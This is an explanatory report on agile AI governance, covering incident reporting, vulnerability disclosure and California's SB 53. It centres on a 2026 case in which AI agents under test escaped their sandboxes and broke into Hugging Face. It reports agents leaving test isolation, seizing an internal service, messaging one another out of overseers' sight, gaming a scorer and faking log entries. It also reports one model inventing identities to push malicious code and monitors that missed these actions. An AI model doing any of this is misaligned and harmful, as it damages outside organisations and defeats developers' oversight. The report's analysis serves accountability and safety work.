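# Agile governance of AI: incident reporting, vulnerability disclosure and repeated assessment

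## What agile governance is and why it is proposed for AI

Agile governance is a way of overseeing a technology while people are still building it and already using it. Companies, regulators and outside researchers watch how the technology behaves, report problems, assess and correct them, and change rules that turn out to be wrong. Advance regulation, the usual contrast, requires a developer to satisfy a rule or obtain an approval before building or releasing a system. The two can coexist, as when a drug regulator approves a medicine before anyone may sell it and then keeps collecting reports of side effects for years.

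Suppose a legislature wants to put safety duties on the most capable AI models, and identifies them by the amount of computation used to train them. If the statute sets the threshold and nobody has to review it, the rule is fixed, and it works for as long as training computation is a good guide to what a model can do. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, argues that a rule tied to training scale alone is likely to be incomplete, because recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and scientific reasoning also came from further training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A developer could stay under the threshold and still release the kind of model the legislature meant to cover. In a revisable version of the rule, the legislature would let an agency change the threshold and require it to review the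 threshold every six months, based on what models can now do and what has gone wrong with them.

### Why rules fall behind

The best-known argument for the second kind of rule is the pacing problem, the idea that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change in small steps. The World Economic Forum's toolkit for regulators, *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), lists the pacing problem alongside two others. Regulators struggle when an innovation's effects fall partly outside their sector or territory, and they struggle to decide who should manage a risk when many parties contribute to it. The toolkit proposes replacing "regulate-and-forget" with "adapt-and-learn". General-purpose AI raises all three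 problems, since a hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model.

Passing laws faster would not be enough, because a technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology as it is that changing it is slow and expensive. This is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). For example, a regulator could easily have a new chatbot altered in its first month, but would not yet know what changes to ask for. By the time the regulator knows, hospitals and schools have arranged their work around the chatbot, and every alteration disrupts something that somebody relies on.

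One response is precaution, which in its strict form means holding a technology back until its developers show that it is safe. Collingridge preferred what he called intelligent trial and error, which means keeping decisions decentralised, designing technologies so that people can alter them later, moving in small steps, learning quickly, and limiting the consequences of each mistake. Agile governance is close to this. Monitoring and reporting provide knowledge earlier, and an agreed procedure for changing a system or a rule makes late change easier. Like trial and error, it depends on mistakes having tolerable consequences, and critics object that some harms from AI could not be corrected afterwards.

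The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the dilemma, as it applies to AI, the "evidence dilemma". As Xavier explains it, governments may entrench weak or badly aimed measures if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to harm if they wait for better evidence. He recommends that public bodies act on the evidence they have, state what they are unsure of, and review their arrangements every quarter or half-year. He also recommends that they agree on triggers in advance, so that a certain pattern of incidents, for example, automatically leads to tighter access controls or a suspension. Xavier presents these recommendations as a synthesis of existing work and has not tested them.

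### Where the idea comes from

The word "agile" comes from software development, where it describes teams that write, test and revise a program in short rounds because they expect the requirements to change. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Governance* (2018) applied the word to public policy. It defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" and acknowledges that governments no longer make policy alone. This definition is loose and doesn't specify what policymakers should do in practice.

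A study group that Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set up in 2019 published a first report, *Governance Innovation*, in July 2020 and a second a year later. In the second, METI (2021) proposed a cycle to replace models of governance "whose goals and procedures are fixed in advance": analyse conditions and risks, set goals, design a system, operate it, evaluate it and improve it. The "system" includes the technology, the organisation that runs it and the rules that apply to it. The cycle has two loops. In the inner loop, the people in charge check whether the system meets its goals and redesign it if it does not. In the outer loop, they check whether outside conditions have changed so much that the goals themselves need revising.

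METI gives the example of an online marketplace. One of the company's goals is to protect buyers, which it pursues with software that looks for illegal listings and a desk that takes complaints. In the inner loop, the company improves the software or the desk if illegal listings keep getting through. In the outer loop, it reconsiders what protecting a buyer means, as it may have to if the marketplace begins to let AI agents buy on people's behalf (an extension of the example, not METI's). According to METI, the outer loop and the duty to account to outsiders distinguish agile governance from the ordinary plan-do-check-act cycle used in business. Agile governance also has to involve more people than agile software development and is generally slower, since a round in software takes between a week and a month.

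METI put businesses at the centre of the scheme because they hold most of the information about how their systems are designed and run. That is realistic, but the company that knows most about a fault often has reasons to keep quiet about it, a problem that recurs throughout AI governance. Reporting duties and disclosure deadlines are largely attempts to get this information out.

Governments endorsed the general approach in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021). The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, and its recommendations do not bind its members. This one calls for "adaptive, iterative, and flexible regulatory assessment cycles" and for more experiments supervised by regulators. The OECD recognised that flexible rules may give officials more discretion and lead to case-by-case trade-offs,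 so it wanted governments to earn public support with evidence, open consultation and close monitoring of results. Ministers also asked for a report within five years, by October 2026, on whether the recommendation was still relevant.

At first, there was little evidence that the methods worked. The World Economic Forum conceded in its 2020 toolkit that in many cases there was "too little evidence of the impact of these initiatives to definitively recommend them".

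By January 2026 the Forum had published a more confident case, this time about AI in particular. In *Agile AI governance*, Banifatemi and Yee Amezaga argue that the most serious operational risks appear some time after release, as systems adapt or interact with other systems, and that periodic audits cannot catch them. They recommend continuous monitoring, with automated attacks on a company's own models to find weaknesses, alerts when a model behaves abnormally, and policies that tighten or loosen in response. They also ask governments to standardise incident reporting and to protect companies that come forward early. Banifatemi is Chief Responsible AI Officer at Cognizant, an IT services company, and the article gives Cognizant's TRUST Framework as an example of the monitoring it recommends. They also claim, without giving figures, that organisations with systematic monitoring have fewer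 deployment delays. That claim needs better support because it comes from a seller, but the argument about when risks appear does not depend on it.

### The cycle in five steps

For a problem with an AI system, the cycle comes down to five steps, and different people act at each.

1. Detect. The developer usually has the best view. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, describe several layers of automatic detection: fast filters on what goes into and comes out of a model, slower and more thorough checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Users, researchers and journalists find much of the rest. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.
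2. Report. Whoever found the problem tells someone who can act on it. A researcher tells the developer, a developer tells a regulator, an injured person tells a public database or the press. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries and sets out the choices that the designer of a reporting system faces, among them who reports to whom, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters may stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.
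3. Assess. The developer's staff, a regulator or an independent investigator works out how serious the problem is and what caused it. They need technical records, such as what users asked for and what an AI agent did, and organisational ones, such as who approved a late change to the design.
4. Correct. The developer repairs the system, restricts it or withdraws it. Often that is only half the job, because other companies have built the system into their own products and have to install the repair themselves.
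5. Revise the rule. This falls to whoever wrote the rule, which may be a legislature, a regulator, a standards body, or a company with a safety policy of its own.

A failure at one step can undo good work at the others. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, because the signs are spread across developers, cloud providers and the businesses that build on a model. They add that automatic monitors produce many alerts, which people have to sort into real and false.

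### Incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose an AI agent that is tidying a company's files tries to delete the customer database. If it succeeds, that is an incident. If a permission check stops it, that is a near miss. If the permission check has a flaw that an outsider could use to access the database, the flaw is a vulnerability, even if no one ever uses it. A vulnerability is a condition rather than an event, and it can go unnoticed for years.

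Definitions differ on where to draw the line between the first two. In the OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an AI incident requires actual harm, while an "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also accepts events in which harm nearly happened. Legislators have mostly written narrower definitions for the events that companies must report. Sidhu and colleagues also ask whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people in many places, is one incident or many, which none of these definitions settles. Until people agree on an answer, a rising or falling count of incidents is hard to interpret.

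Near misses matter because they reveal a weakness before it causes harm. Aviation investigators study serious near misses as well as crashes. International rules tell them to find causes rather than assign blame, so pilots and engineers have less reason to withhold information. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI.

### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

The first four steps are most settled in software security. A person who finds a vulnerability can warn the public, which also alerts attackers, or stay silent, which leaves the flaw unfixed. The usual solution is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix or an agreed deadline. The CERT Coordination Center's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the process as a repeated choice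 of how to act on the report and whom to inform next, which ends once no action or notification remains.

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, sets out the standard steps in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which it wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The finder reports the flaw privately, and the software supplier acknowledges the report, ideally within two or three business days. The supplier's staff then judge whether the flaw is real, how dangerous it is and how soon it needs attention, a step called triage. The supplier develops a fix, lets the finder check that it works, and looks for other flaws of the same type. Finally, the supplier publishes a notice listing the affected versions and what users should do. The notice includes a CVE number, the flaw's unique identifier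 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a shared catalogue of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. If a supplier includes the fix in an update without mentioning it, users are far less likely to install the update because they do not know what it is for.

An embargo keeps the flaw secret between the private report and the public notice, while the supplier prepares a fix. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw independently, and that information about the flaw is more likely to leak when many parties have it. They ask suppliers to publish a time frame but do not prescribe one.

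The customary deadline is 90 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, is among those that use it. Its policy is also a small example of a rule that is repeatedly revised. In 2021, as Willis (2025) recounts, the team moved to a "90+30" model: a supplier has 90 days to fix a flaw, and if it meets that deadline, users get a further 30 days to install the fix before the team discloses the details. The team then noticed a delay that the rule did not address. A chip maker might finish a fix on time, while the companies that sell devices containing the chip had not yet passed it on to their customers. So in July 2025 the team kept the 90-day deadline but began a trial in which it announces, about a week after each report, which supplier received it, which product it concerns and when the 90 days run out. The announcement includes no technical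 details that would help an attacker. For example, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list shows a report to Apple on 30 October 2026 with an expiry date of 28 January 2027.

### Questions for each case

Project Zero could change its policy by writing a new one. Legislatures and regulators move more slowly, and a company under commercial pressure may prefer to repair a fault and say little about it. Repairing faults without changing the rules is useful, but it omits the last step of the cycle. Four questions therefore apply to every case, whether it concerns a break-in, a reporting law or a faulty update: how fast someone found the problem, who learned of it and in what order, whether anyone fixed it, and whether any rule changed as a result.

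## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 its staff discovered a break-in to part of the system behind the site. The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had been testing for hacking ability. The agents had left their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face and a few other outside organisations. OpenAI had not intended this, and its staff did not find evidence that its own agents were involved until nine days after the break-in began.

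The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI wanted to see the models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that its customers' versions have and relied on isolation to keep the agents away from real systems. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

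The main dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported similar incidents of its own.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training at OpenAI get around limits on internet access; an internal team notices some of this at about the same time |
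| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI's responders to the ExploitGym test; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
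| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the test |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and realise that they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI states publicly that its models were responsible |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to search its own test records |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude models accessed three outside organisations |
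| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |

### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed the intrusion

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its security system gathers signs of unusual activity, and a language model separates likely threats from routine activity. Several of these signs together pointed to an intruder. Staff closed the route that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the matter to law enforcement. On 16 July, five days after the agents first got in, the company disclosed the intrusion publicly. It did not yet know whether the intruder had reached customers' data, but it advised users to replace their access tokens.

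The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face had AI agents read the log, put the events in order, list the credentials the intruder touched and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected.

Staff first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models over the internet, which required sending them large amounts of the attacker's actual commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from launching one. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Running it on the company's own machines also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider.

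The company advised other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. This advice suits Hugging Face's business, since it hosts open-weight models, but the difficulty was real. Its staff also stressed that they were not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. A provider could relax its filters for security teams it has verified in advance.

The notice of 16 July was incomplete, and Hugging Face kept revising its account. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the reconstruction of 27 July added a detailed timeline and findings about customers' content. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its analysis. Later edits corrected the length of the campaign and the description of the datasets. On 30 July Hugging Face also clarified that ExploitGym's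 maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests. If Hugging Face had waited to publish until these details were settled, OpenAI's responders would have had no public notice to connect with what they found on 20 July.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had several chances to catch the problem earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another on an internal service that supplied them with software. OpenAI had not meant them to communicate this way. Around 26 May, an internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.

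On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The test ran until the agents' heavy use knocked the service offline on 4 July. Responders discovered only then that agents had gained administrator control of the service.

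OpenAI handled the software flaw quickly. It took the service offline, blocked the vulnerable route and on 6 July reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes later listed eight CVE entries credited to OpenAI. Coordinated disclosure worked more or less as it should, but repairing the software did not address the separate problem of the agents' behaviour. According to OpenAI, the leaders of its incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

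Even after the announcement of 16 July, OpenAI did not suspect its own tests. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. The alert that finally prompted OpenAI to respond came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned activity inside OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later.

The next day, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left on an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. The companies identified the source of the intrusion by sharing their findings, whatever Californian or EU law may have required them to report.

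The Decoder reported a delay of a week or more between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's realisation. In OpenAI's later timeline, the delay was twelve days from the renewed internet access on 8 July, and nearly eight weeks from the first warning in May. The shutdown was also slow. Staff reported on 23 July that they had stopped all work on that family of research models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version.

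### Anthropic and others search their records

OpenAI's statement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all hacking tests the same day, and reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, in which three different Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data.

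All three took place in test environments built by Irregular, an outside contractor. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three affected organisations, but it could reach only two at first. Neither had noticed anything, and the victims might never have found out without OpenAI's disclosure.

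Anthropic urged other laboratories to carry out the same kind of review, and more incidents soon came to light. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test in which the Institute had deliberately given it internet access. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the Institute's account of the worst case, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. OpenAI disclosed that two more of its models had escaped tests (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*).

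METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also checked its own tests. In an update on 31 August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders.

A finding of no further incidents is only as reliable as the search behind it. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its first review had missed, including a fourth incident from January that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic blamed the gap on its use of an AI agent to search the records, which it had chosen because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

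### What the companies promised and what they have done

OpenAI's plan covers infrastructure, monitoring, training and incident response. Some of it was in force when OpenAI published it, but much was still under way.

| Area | In force by 26 August | Under way or planned |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Stronger isolation for high-risk tests, with no internet route except a controlled cache; the service that the agents took over is gone from the test environment | Narrower network access across all research systems; continuous attack tests by OpenAI's own models |
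| Monitoring | Automated monitors read frontier models' reasoning and actions during training and tests; the worst alerts page staff at any hour | Monitoring of every task in which a model uses tools; automatic shutdown if staff do not respond |
| Training | A new test of whether models attack systems outside their task | More safety material early in training; rewards that discourage cheating; thresholds for intervening in a training run |
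| Incident response | Staff should pause a run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false | A scale of severity; named teams; clear authority to stop work and notify outsiders |

The 30-minute rule addresses the mistake of 27 June, when the test went on because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff need a good reason to let a test continue. OpenAI gave no completion dates for the unfinished items.

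Changing training may be the hardest part. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model OpenAI tried had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed honestly looked for other ways to score. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating, so the models had practised it before July.

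According to OpenAI, the monitors it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own three main incidents, with mixed results. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught the incidents reliably. But monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library and 15 real systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated those statements as true.

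By the end of August, Anthropic had reported more completed work than OpenAI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated check that blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had moved its high-risk tests to stronger isolation and restarted them. It had also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, and part of that training was still on hold. OpenAI had also paused some work on models over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

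Anthropic also changed its rules for outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards. They should now:

- seal the test environment off from the internet by default, and verify this before every test;
- have the model try to break out first, under close supervision, and report any success;
- confirm that each task is solvable;
- watch runs as they happen, and end any that go out of bounds.

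Instructions to the model have to specify what is off limits, phrased as an order. "You should not access the internet" is acceptable, but "You do not have internet access" is a claim that may be false, as it was in these cases. Anthropic says it follows the same practices.

The models' behaviour has improved less than the test environments. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

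### What the outside investigators could confirm

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, to examine how its agents had behaved. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), confirmed the broad outline. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The research model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents in the attack.

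The evidence for these figures is good. Largely with the help of AI, the investigators read about 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They also picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

The findings of Wijk and colleagues seem to conflict on two points with OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. OpenAI describes agents that were trying to find the answers to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. OpenAI also states that no attempt it observed had altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 of their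 transcripts, about 7% of the total, though the two statements may refer to different logs. All the faked entries that the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

The volume of material also limited the investigation. The three relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to do most of the reading. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the research model. OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises and later invited them back twice. They said each return visit substantially deepened their understanding, which suggests that two days would have been far too few.

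OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. It defined the period as 26 June to 13 July. It could also remove non-public information from the published text, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they note. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned corrections would work. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but the public account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI.

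### The critics and the companies' replies

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called for fuller disclosure, and the early record supports her. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's 23-page reconstruction with the brief list OpenAI had offered by late July. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026), written for the conservative outlet Blaze Media, similarly faulted the contractor Irregular for not revealing how serious the problem was. It named OpenAI and Meta alongside Anthropic as companies whose models Irregular had been testing. METR wanted independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents, which the OpenAI inquiry did not cover.

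Kate Klonick, a law professor, warned about self-serving hype. A company that announces that its model broke into a well-defended business is also advertising how capable the model is. Parts of OpenAI's report read like advertising. It calls the incident a "critical shift in the security landscape", recommends that organisations make more use of AI for defence, which OpenAI sells, and argues that the safeguards on OpenAI's commercial products would have caught the agents. The warning is less convincing given that Hugging Face had documented the break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and that a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to reveal that its staff had let the test run on after an alert.

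OpenAI responded to the demand for detail by publishing the 38-page report of 26 August and giving access to METR and Redwood. It argued that the lessons applied to the whole industry and said it was still reviewing how it responds to misbehaviour by its models. Anthropic released one transcript and at first withheld the rest, saying they could expose the organisations Claude had attacked.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to disregard evidence that the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing its task. The company conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude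 had written, and said that its wish to disclose quickly had limited its early analysis. It has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. Under the agreement, which initially runs for eight weeks, METR receives transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information.

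## California's incident-reporting law

California was the first US state to require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to report safety incidents to the government. Its law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. The law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion.

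SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting a model down. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study ordered by Newsom, recommended that developers report adverse events and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Wiener drew on the report for SB 53. Lawmakers narrowed the new bill before passing it, and by September 2025, according to a California Assembly analysis, some kinds of incident counted only if someone was harmed.

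### Who has to report, and how quickly

California's law requires every frontier developer to report incidents. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined. The fines are up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would have to report incidents but could not be fined under the act for failing to do so.

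The act's term for a reportable event is a "critical safety incident", and there are four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
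4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

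The developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which could be the police instead of OES, within 24 hours.

The report need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause or propose a correction. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises state reporting laws for not specifying what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep. The outside investigators at OpenAI could read about 1,300 transcripts because OpenAI had kept them, but SB 53's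 reporting rules don't require developers to keep such transcripts.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review reports from the public.

Outsiders will see little of this material because the act exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. OES and the attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation, notes that even those recipients may get versions with trade secrets removed. OES must also send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California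 Agency Reports' *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, the state's official listing.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under the four definitions

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported this conclusion but did not quote any reasoning from him on the separate definitions. Readers can check those definitions against what OpenAI and the outside investigators have published.

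| Kind of incident | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights | Agents broke into Hugging Face and used stolen credentials | Death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Agents carried out a cyberattack without oversight and evaded OpenAI's control | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control | Agents left their test environment and attacked another company | Death or bodily injury |
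| Deception of the developer | Some agents faked log entries | Arguable |

The first and third types of incident require "death or bodily injury", so neither applies here. OpenAI plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was physically injured. The act's whistleblower chapter has its own, broader list of critical safety incidents, in which theft of model weights also counts if it leads to property damage.

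The agents' conduct fits the definition of the second kind in two ways because they carried out an unsupervised cyberattack and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was too small to qualify, and a fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion threshold.

The fourth kind is the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed, and it is less clear whether it applied here. The law excludes some evaluations, but only in its definition of this kind, and the exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI could argue that its agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than the company,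 and that small, obvious fakes did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The outside investigators published their finding of faked entries on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow testified. In December, the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still said it was unclear whether the intrusion had met the threshold.

A wider definition would not have been enough without a shorter deadline. OpenAI's responders found on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service. If the law had covered any loss of control, whether or not anyone was hurt, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 24-hour deadline would have required OpenAI to tell OES by 6 July, the day before it resumed its tests. It is unclear whether OES would have known what to do with the report.

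### What has happened since

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face and, because it includes the word "could", might also cover some failed attempts. It would probably not cover the takeover of OpenAI's own internal service, which was the clearest warning before the attack.

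The request could also benefit OpenAI commercially. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites Darren Kimura, a technology executive, who pointed out that a company of OpenAI's size can absorb costs that smaller competitors may not be able to. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Cost is a stronger objection to compulsory monitoring than to a duty to send the state a short report.

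Senator Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law, though he did not consider the work finished. By September, he was running for Congress and told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. The text of SB 1047 gives his claim some support. It defined a safety incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously without a user's request, and it gave developers 72 hours to report.

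Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The act requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". But this annual review need not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", which decided the Hugging Face case.

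Bauer-Kahan also said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Attorney General Rob Bonta has since sued OpenAI over the intrusion. He claims that the company did not adequately secure and monitor its models during testing (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A developer can therefore be sued over an incident that it had no duty to report.

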